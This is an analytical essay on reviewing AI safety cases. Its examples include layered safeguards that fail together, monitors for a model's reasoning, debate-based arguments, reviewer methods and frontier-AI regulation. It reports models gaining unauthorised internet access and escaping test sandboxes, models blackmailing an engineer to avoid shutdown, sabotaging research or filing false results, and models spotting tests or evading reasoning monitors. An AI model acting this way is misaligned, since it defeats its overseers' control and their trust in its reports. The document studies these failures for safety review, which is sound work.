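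METR's account has its own limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could redact confidential information, though METR reported that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it noted. The main numbers are approximate, but an error of a few hundred agents would not affect the claim of isolation.

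Other organisations had similar failures that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside firm misconfigured a test environment and left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic blamed its operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A model with better judgement might have noticed the open connection and not used it.

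In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed what the company's strongest models had found when they attacked its rebuilt research environment: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These findings show that the testing was serious, but they also raise the question of how many flaws remain.

A method that ecologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one team of attackers finds 20 flaws, a second team working separately finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. This estimate is probably too low, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard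 for the other. It could be much too low if both teams use the same AI model.

### When safeguards fail together

Because any single barrier can fail, developers use several. OpenAI describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. Such layers add less protection if they fail for the same reasons.

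Suppose two layers each miss 1 in 100 harmful actions. If they fail independently, both miss the same action 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a fraction *β* of each layer's failures has a cause that also defeats the other. If each layer misses a fraction *p*, the share of harmful actions that gets past both is

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* at 1 in 100, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Harmful actions that get past both layers |
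|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the two layers together are roughly ten times weaker than a developer would calculate by multiplying their failure rates. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common cause alone lets through 1 in 1,000. The developer would do better to find that cause and remove it.

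Common causes of failure are easy to overlook. Two monitors may both depend on the model's written reasoning, or two barriers may run on the same faulty service. A company might also use one AI model to check another trained on much the same data. Attackers make joint failures more likely by looking for cases in which every layer fails.

Testers can estimate how often two layers miss the same harmful actions by testing both on the same cases. Suppose each layer catches 99% of harmful actions and testers plant 10,000, of which the first layer misses 100. If the layers fail independently, the second will miss about one of those 100. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, it will miss about 11. A developer who reports only each layer's catch rate leaves out the most important number, which is how many harmful actions get past both.

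After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and added two layers of blocks that it described as independent. A reviewer would want evidence of that independence, such as a test in which someone switches off one layer and attacks the other.

### Correcting a fault so that it stays corrected

OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During research it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring because, in its view, nobody can yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, and OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour. It tests that behaviour before employees get access, but if the tests reveal a fault, the company has to know whether retraining will remove it or only hide it from the tests.

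The Anthropic study *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up on an earlier finding that models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often, on average, it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

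| What the extra training contained | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 22% |
| Claude declining to misbehave in dilemmas like those in the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with Claude also explaining its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

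Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the tests, had only a small effect. Adding the reasons for that behaviour worked much better. The advice data worked as well as the largest dataset, with about one twenty-eighth as much material, even though in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice.

More importantly, training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't improve results in separate automated audits, which looked for misbehaviour in other settings. The model trained on advice did best overall in these audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way before release, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from its training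 it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

A fall from 22% to 1% on a known test is poor evidence of correction if the developer trained the system on similar cases. The regulator should ask what the training contained and keep some tests secret from the developer.

Other experiments give more hope that faults can be corrected. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise repairs for ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best repairs also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But public benchmarks could already measure all ten faults. Developers may find it much harder to repair a fault that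 appears only after an agent has worked in a customer's network for two days.

The same repair can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models learned different values depending on the specification. A developer who reuses a repair on a new model therefore has to test it again, and the safety case needs a record of the earlier training as well as the repair.

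By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that certain kinds of training generalize in older models, but it suggests that such success is still the exception, even at the company that reported it. A regulator should therefore presume that a repair works only in narrow contexts until the developer has shown otherwise.

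Developers also need to know what caused the behaviour they are trying to correct. After the July break-in, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. Because a full inquiry could take weeks or months, correction is too slow for an emergency, and the developer has to be able to stop or contain the system in the meantime.

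### Evidence from inside the model

Clymer and colleagues hoped for evidence from a model's internal workings, which would be strong because it wouldn't depend on what the model says or how it behaves in tests. But such evidence would seem to need a complete understanding of the model, and two of the leading research teams have moved away from that goal. Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more immediate problems. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months.

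For now, interpretability has more modest uses, such as monitoring, as in the detectors at the first stage of OpenAI's system. Researchers can build a deception detector by recording a model's internal activity in examples of honest and deceptive behaviour and finding a pattern that separates them. The detector can raise an alarm even if the model has written nothing suspicious. As with any monitor, testers must measure its detection and false-alarm rates, and it may miss kinds of deception absent from the examples.

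It could still add a lot to a safety case that already has a monitor for written reasoning. A model that stops writing down its plans evades that monitor but not necessarily this one, so the two should have fewer failures in common. In the earlier calculation on layers, lowering the share of common failures from 10% to 1% makes the pair more than five times stronger, even if neither monitor improves.

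The other use is in investigations. After a model has done something harmful, its developer wants to know what it was "thinking" and which features of the situation led it to act. Lindsey's team has helped investigate Anthropic's own security incidents in this way. The explanation can show the developer which fault to correct, but a reviewer can't use it as evidence that the model has no other faults.

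### A case built on debate

All the evidence so far assumes that people can tell good behaviour from bad. That becomes doubtful when a model does work its supervisors can't easily check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that such a model is safe. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

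In a debate, two copies of the model argue over an answer. Each tries to expose flaws in the other's argument, and a human judge decides which made the better case. The developer trains the model by rewarding the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a model trained to win learns to be honest, even on questions the judge couldn't have answered alone.

The safety case makes four main claims:

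1. Training has made the model good at debate.
2. A model that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The model won't become much less honest while the company is using it.
4. The company uses the model only for work in which some errors are tolerable.

A high score is not enough to support the first claim. Training can only reward strategies the model tries, so if the model never tries an honest objection, or deliberately avoids it, nobody will know that a better strategy existed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore require some guarantee that the model has explored widely enough, which nobody can yet give for a large model.

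The second claim is the most doubtful. A dishonest debater might construct an argument so long that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the mistake in it in the time available. The claim also fails if a debater can learn to exploit the judges' errors. Experiments with human judges could provide evidence on both points, but only for questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

To support the third claim, the developer keeps training the model on debates about its real work. This can correct a gradual decline in honesty, but it can't undo a single disastrous action, which is why the case needs the fourth claim. Suppose the agent runs 10,000 experiments and reports 1% of them falsely. Those 100 false reports may do little lasting damage if the company bases each important decision on several experiments. But one dishonest action would be too many if the same agent could send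 the company's most dangerous model to an outsider. A developer who uses the debate argument would therefore have to show, without relying on the agent's honesty, that the agent cannot take such an action.

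## How a reviewer tests the case

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the system, so the reviewer has to assume the case may be wrong and look for where it fails. British inspectors have done this for decades without repeating the operator's work. ONR's inspectors sample a nuclear safety case, concentrating on untried features and the parts where a mistake would do the most harm. Inspectors of chemical sites use HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Manual*, a published set of criteria. Specialists assess the parts in their own field, and inspectors later visit the site to check that the valves and alarms described in the document exist and work.

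A reviewer of Patchwork, the fictional agent that repairs business software, could proceed in a similar order:

| Step | What the reviewer asks | What might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does every claim have an argument and evidence? | Nothing shows that Patchwork won't plant flaws deliberately |
| Scope and threshold | Is this the system on sale, and did the limit come before the result? | The limit of 40 practice tasks has no date |
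| Access | Can the reviewer see the raw evidence and question the people who produced it? | The company has supplied the specialists' average estimate but not the individual ones |
| Defeaters | What would make each claim false? | Customers approve changes without reading them |
| Sample of the evidence | Does a repeated test give the same result? | The model solves tasks it had supposedly failed |
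| Confidence | How likely is the whole argument to hold? | One weak claim drags down the rest |
| Verdict | Accept, accept with conditions, return or refuse? | Return |

### Checks that come before the argument

The first three steps take little time, and a case that fails any of them should go back to its author before anybody spends weeks on it. Completeness is easiest to check when the author has numbered the claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the structure of a safety case, though it isn't called one. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims. The seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that Anthropic hasn't overlooked a serious way harm could occur. The owner of the lift recorded the same kind of belief as an assumption, in an oval marked A. The section also lists its own limitations, including that models may recognise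 tests more often than Anthropic believes.

To check the scope, the reviewer compares the system in the tests with the one on sale. Patchwork's testers might have used the model from March while customers get the one from May. The company can prevent this mistake by recording a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The reviewer also asks when the company set its limits. The score of 14 is informative if the company chose the limit of 40 tasks in January, before testing, but if it chose the limit the day after seeing the score, the reviewer has to ask why it didn't choose 20.

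Besides the finished safety case, the reviewer needs the test records, including abandoned and failed runs, and a version of the model without trained refusals. The reviewer also needs to talk to the engineers, who know which results surprised them. A regulator may have a legal right to all this, but a reviewer invited by the developer sees only what the developer agrees to show. The developer and the invited reviewer should therefore agree in writing on who can remove material from the published review and whether the reviewer may say that something is missing.

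### Looking for what would overturn a claim

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built the search for defeaters into Assurance 2.0, a method that extends the Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) describes how the people working on a case record each doubt beside the step it threatens, then answer it, change the claim, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard is that no credible new information should be able to overturn the conclusion. Nobody can be sure of having met this standard, but a reviewer can apply it by asking at every step what new information could change the verdict.

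Patchwork's claim 1, that the model can't help an amateur attack computer systems as well as a junior professional could, is open to at least three such doubts:

- A doubt about the claim: a hobbyist publishes an account of breaking into a company with Patchwork's help.
- A doubt about the evidence: testers ran one copy at a time, though an attacker could run 50 together.
- A doubt about the inference: a model that fails difficult tasks may still help an amateur send a million fraudulent emails.

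Some doubts about a test do not weaken the safety case. If the 200 practice tasks had leaked into the training data, the model would probably have scored too high, so a low score would still support an argument that it lacks the ability being tested. The same leak would undermine a claim that Patchwork writes safe code, because that claim depends on a high score.

A reviewer can start with the six assumptions in Patchwork's case, because the company offers no evidence for them. The reviewer should directly check any assumptions about the company's own safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Reasoning about how well the filters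 work would not have uncovered the lapse, because finding it required someone to check that they were on.

### Repeating part of the evidence

Few reviewers can repeat every test, but a small sample can expose a bad result if the developer doesn't know in advance which tests the reviewer will choose. Patchwork's company reports that the model failed 186 of the 200 practice tasks. Suppose the reviewer picks 20 of the failed tasks at random, reruns them with better tools, and sees the model solve three. At that rate, it would solve about 28 of the 186, raising its score from 14 to 42, above the limit of 40.

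A sample of 20 is too small to prove that the model is over the limit. The true number of extra successes could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 70. But the company has to show that the model is below the limit, and it can no longer do so with its original test.

Records are easier to check. If 5% of the 3,000 records of Patchwork's changes were wrong, a reviewer who examined 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This is the 3/*n* rule again, and it works well here because records, unlike attackers, don't adapt to the reviewer.

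### Putting a number on confidence

A result supports a claim only to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow measures of this from the philosophy of science, one of which uses the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Patchwork's company ran three drills and suspended the agent within an hour each time, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. The chance of three successes in a row is 97% if the company can do this 99% of the time, and still 22% if it can do it only 60% of the time. The result is therefore about 4.5 times as likely at the higher success rate, so a reviewer who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be about 82% confident in the higher one.

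The reviewer then has to combine the claims. Suppose that Patchwork's case needs all five of its claims to be true and that the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, confidence in all five is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

If a safety case depends on five claims all being true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, their confidence that all five are true should be between 75% and 95%, even if the claims aren't independent. It can't be lower because five doubts of 5% add up to at most 25%, and it can't be higher than their confidence in a single claim. A reviewer who is nearly certain of each claim may therefore need to be much less certain of the conclusion.

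A score of 95% would be generous for most of Patchwork's claims. A sceptical reviewer might score the case like this, adding a line for the step from the five claims to the top one:

| Part of the case | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: the model can't raise an amateur's hacking to a junior professional's level | 80% | Testers may not have brought out its full ability |
| Claim 2: no copy can reach a computer outside its workspace | 97% | The barrier may have an undiscovered fault |
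| Claim 3: its changes contain no more dangerous flaws than people's | 60% | It may plant flaws, or customers may check less carefully |
| Claim 4: copies can't spread harmful instructions | 90% | Attackers may find a wording that passes the filter |
| Claim 5: the company will suspend the agent in time | 82% | The company ran only three drills |
| Together, the claims keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 | 70% | This rests on the specialists' estimates |

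Multiplying these gives 24%. The figure could be higher if the doubts overlap, but never above the 60% for claim 3. An agent can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad, so this doesn't mean that Patchwork has a 76% chance of causing a disaster. The table is mainly useful for showing where more work would help. Raising claim 3 from 60% to 90% would lift the total to 36%, while raising claim 2 from 97% to 99% would hardly change it.

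Low confidence also undermines a small risk estimate. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 if the argument holds and 1 in 50 if it fails. With 77% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is

0.77 × 0.001 + 0.23 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0054,

or about 1 in 190, more than five times the threshold. Most of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

Several pieces of evidence can also support the same claim without each being necessary. Anthropic's August report argues that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", using four lines of reasoning that each reach only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This can be sound if the lines are independent. If a reviewer starts with a 50% probability of misalignment and each line divides the odds by four, the probability falls to about 0.4%. But if there is a 10% chance that a single flaw makes all four lines worthless, such as the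 model recognising that it was being tested, the probability can't fall below 5%. The reviewer should look for a shared flaw before counting the lines.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of scoring in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applying Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, but producing them improved the case. They also had language models act as a panel of experts who give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. This makes the scoring easy to repeat and leaves a record of the reasons, but models trained on similar data may agree because they make the same mistakes. The deciding official should see the largest doubts as well as the total, since two cases that score 77% can have different faults.

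### Giving a verdict

If the reviewer accepts the case, the developer can go ahead as the case describes. If a doubt remains but the risk it creates can be contained, the reviewer can set conditions, such as a daily cap on the number of changes each customer can approve. The reviewer returns a case if more work might fill a gap in it, and refuses it if the risk is above the threshold or the developer has concealed evidence.

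Nuclear regulators have used conditions on a large scale. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the safety systems of a new reactor design, the EPR, weren't independent enough of the systems that ran it in normal operation. For Britain, the designers added a backup that didn't use computers. The British regulators gave the design interim acceptance in December 2011, with 31 issues outstanding, and full acceptance a year later. The delay didn't harm the public, because no EPR was running in Britain in the meantime. A software company that can sell its agent while it works on the conditions has less reason to hurry, so each condition should have a deadline and a penalty, such as automatic suspension.

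The reviewer should return Patchwork's safety case to the company. The company could fix claim 3 by training a copy of the agent to plant flaws and counting how many the scanner and the human programmers catch. If they catch nearly all the flaws, the company no longer has to assume that Patchwork is trustworthy.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR accepted the conclusion but found that Anthropic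 hadn't adequately supported it. Anthropic then planned changes to the text, and METR published an updated review beside the original. This was close to returning a case for revision, except that METR had no power to hold anything up until the new version was ready.

The August report is 186 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections of it, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and didn't alter any conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a document can find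 gaps in its argument, but they couldn't have discovered that a filter was off.

METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold in the company's safety framework, which METR thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the review, explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to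 AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but only a reviewer with the private version could tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

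METR published its larger assessment of the same question on the same day. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but didn't ask for or get access to try those models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

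The published evidence is compatible with much of that range. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

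METR at least listed the things it had seen but couldn't describe. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check before METR reached a conclusion. The check was meant to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

The estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 and the threshold was 2, so nobody could show that Anthropic was below it. A rule that presumes a system unsafe would treat the threshold as crossed. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

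### OpenAI's rules for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reviewing its own work before a model is finished. They apply to the reinforcement-learning stage of training, so they go some way to meet the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers start their safety cases too late. Before starting or continuing a frontier run, the team must explain in writing how its training methods, its containment and its monitoring keep the risk down. OpenAI's guidelines then set out a review:

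1. Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
3. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check that it is valid.
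4. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a prepared plan to pause every affected run.
5. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

The leaders in charge of a run are also held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI acknowledged how far this falls short of practice in aviation or nuclear power. "We treat safety cases as an aspirational north star we are building towards," OpenAI wrote, attributing the gap to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

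The automatic pause is the most convincing of these rules because it works even if everyone is asleep or reluctant to stop the run. The required dissent is nearly as valuable, since an insider knows which tests the team skipped. The vetoes are harder to assess because the three people who can each stop a run are all executives of the company that wants it to continue. A reviewer who has never seen any of them use the veto can't tell whether the safety cases were good or the executives were timid. OpenAI could help by publishing how many runs its leaders delayed or stopped.

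Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke rules on sensitive information and were suspected of sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation, according to 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026). In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied that they didn't believe they had exceeded their job mandates. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

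Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals, but staff who fear reprisal will write less frank dissents. A company that wants honest dissents has to state clearly what staff may tell outside auditors, which is one of the letter's requests.

### When everyone assumes the system is safe

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had presented the aircraft's safety case as complete two years earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as a paper exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified without making this clear to its customer. The independent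 adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

The Nimrod safety case had an author, a customer and an independent reviewer, so having all three doesn't guarantee safety. The Haddon-Cave inquiry found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. It recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and writing them with the people who operate the aircraft. A reviewer of an AI system can take a simpler precaution by asking for the list of hazards and counting how many are still open. The reviewer should also be wary of the argument that a model is safe because hundreds of millions of people already use it without disaster, which closely resembles the argument that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

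Leveson, the MIT engineer, thinks the problem is the task itself. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson thinks safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that defeaters and written dissents do this. The reply is fair if someone other than the author raises the doubts and has enough time to pursue them. An author who lists ten defeaters and answers all ten may have chosen easy ones. A reviewer can go further by setting the case aside for a week and writing the strongest argument they can that Patchwork is dangerous, then checking whether the company's case answers it.

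### Whether there will be time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepts that rigorous safety cases would be valuable but doubts that companies will produce them. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Greenblatt argues that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies won't have time to develop the necessary science. They would need to rule out scheming or contain it reliably, and to secure their models against the most capable thieves. A company that couldn't do this would have to stop, perhaps for years, and its leaders might instead decide the world would be safer if they stayed ahead of less careful rivals. Greenblatt concludes that safety researchers should put more effort into measures that a hurried company would adopt.

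Events since then mostly support the prediction. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration after it had released a model that it rated Critical for hacking. But Greenblatt's argument is about what companies will do voluntarily. If the law forbade a release without an adequate case, the shortage of time would not excuse the company. The objection would then be political, that a government might not hold back its own industry while other countries went ahead.

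A case that fails the highest standard can still be useful. When METR objected to the February report, it asked Anthropic only to support its claims, not to prove that a catastrophe was nearly impossible. But officials may accept a modest case as though it were a rigorous one. A reviewer can make this less likely by stating the confidence level in the verdict, so that nobody can later describe 24% confidence as approval.

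### Depending on the developer

Every reviewer of a frontier model needs skill and data that are mostly inside the companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free in its work. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. After the 2025 pilot, METR acknowledged that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer that was trying to game the review.

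Nuclear inspectors face milder versions of these problems. Many trained in the industry, and operators produce most of the analysis they read. ONR copes partly by charging operators for its work, which lets it employ its own specialists and commission independent research without needing any operator's goodwill. An AI regulator could do the same, and could bar its reviewers from taking a job with a company whose case they had recently assessed. It would still have to match the salaries of some of the richest employers in the world or lose its best reviewers.

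Data is the harder problem because a reviewer can't ask for a record without knowing that it exists. Spot checks of the company's computers and protected conversations with its staff would help. The regulator could also test its reviewers the way developers test monitors, by planting ten known faults in an old safety case and counting how many the reviewers find.

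## Who can demand a safety case and who can stop a release

METR told Anthropic in February 2026 that the company hadn't adequately supported its argument, but Anthropic didn't need METR's permission to carry on. Delaying a model requires a gate, a point at which work may not continue until a named person or body has approved it. Only a law can impose a gate on an unwilling company. By December 2026 the EU, China and three American states had laws that applied to frontier models. Chinese officials could refuse a launch in advance and the European Commission could order a model off the market, while the American states relied on disclosure. None of these laws made a company wait for an official to accept its safety case, a requirement Britain has applied to oil platforms since the 1990s.

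### The rules in force

| Regime | What the company produces | When | Who judges it | Can anyone block the release? | Is it a safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Safety and Security Model Report | By release, with a short extension in some cases | The company, though the Commission can investigate | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Close to one |
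| California, with similar laws in New York and Illinois | Safety framework, public disclosures and incident reports | In California, disclosures by the day of release | The company | No | No, a summary |
| China | Security assessment with test results | Before a public launch | The Cyberspace Administration | Yes | No, a checklist |
| White House accord | Internal controls for an outside auditor to examine | Auditors in place by 31 December 2026 | An auditor the company hires | Not by law | No |

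The EU's report comes closest to a safety case because a company that signs the Code of Practice must justify in detail why it considers the model's severe risks acceptable, describe its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. If it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report, it can deliver the full version up to 15 working days after release. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

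Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that make general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a severe risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, through an API or with the source code. It can tell the company to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it under Article 93. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

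These powers are serious, but the Commission has to justify using them. It can order a company to reduce a severe risk only after finding a "serious and substantiated concern" in its own evaluation, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. If the model's weights had been openly released, a withdrawal order would come too late. The Commission hears about models early, though, because a company must notify it within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass 10²⁵ operations. If officials asked for a draft of the report at that stage, they could find its gaps before the release date.

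California's SB 53 requires much less reasoning. A developer with revenue above $500 million and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework. By the day it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risks from using models internally. The state can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but a company that honestly publishes a weak argument has complied. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company these duties cover.

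The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a company to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor negotiated, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits that prohibition and is closer to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York law with those of California and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. One such choice is how much reasoning a summary must contain. An official who kept asking for the argument behind each conclusion could get something close to a safety case without a new law.

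Of these regimes, only China's sets a real precondition for release. Since 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. The assessment is prescriptive. Under the technical document that Chinese standards officials issued in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a bank it should refuse and no more than 5% of those in a bank it should answer. If the first bank has 500 questions, the model can answer 25 of them and still pass. Most of the risks the document lists concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breach of privacy, so a pass is weak evidence about hacking or loss of control. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that use a model only internally.

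The US federal government relies on an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards they audit against are settled.

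The accord may have more force than its voluntary status suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing law as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". An informal arrangement like this can work while companies want the government's goodwill. But a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly has no decision to appeal, and the next president could abandon the arrangement without asking Congress.

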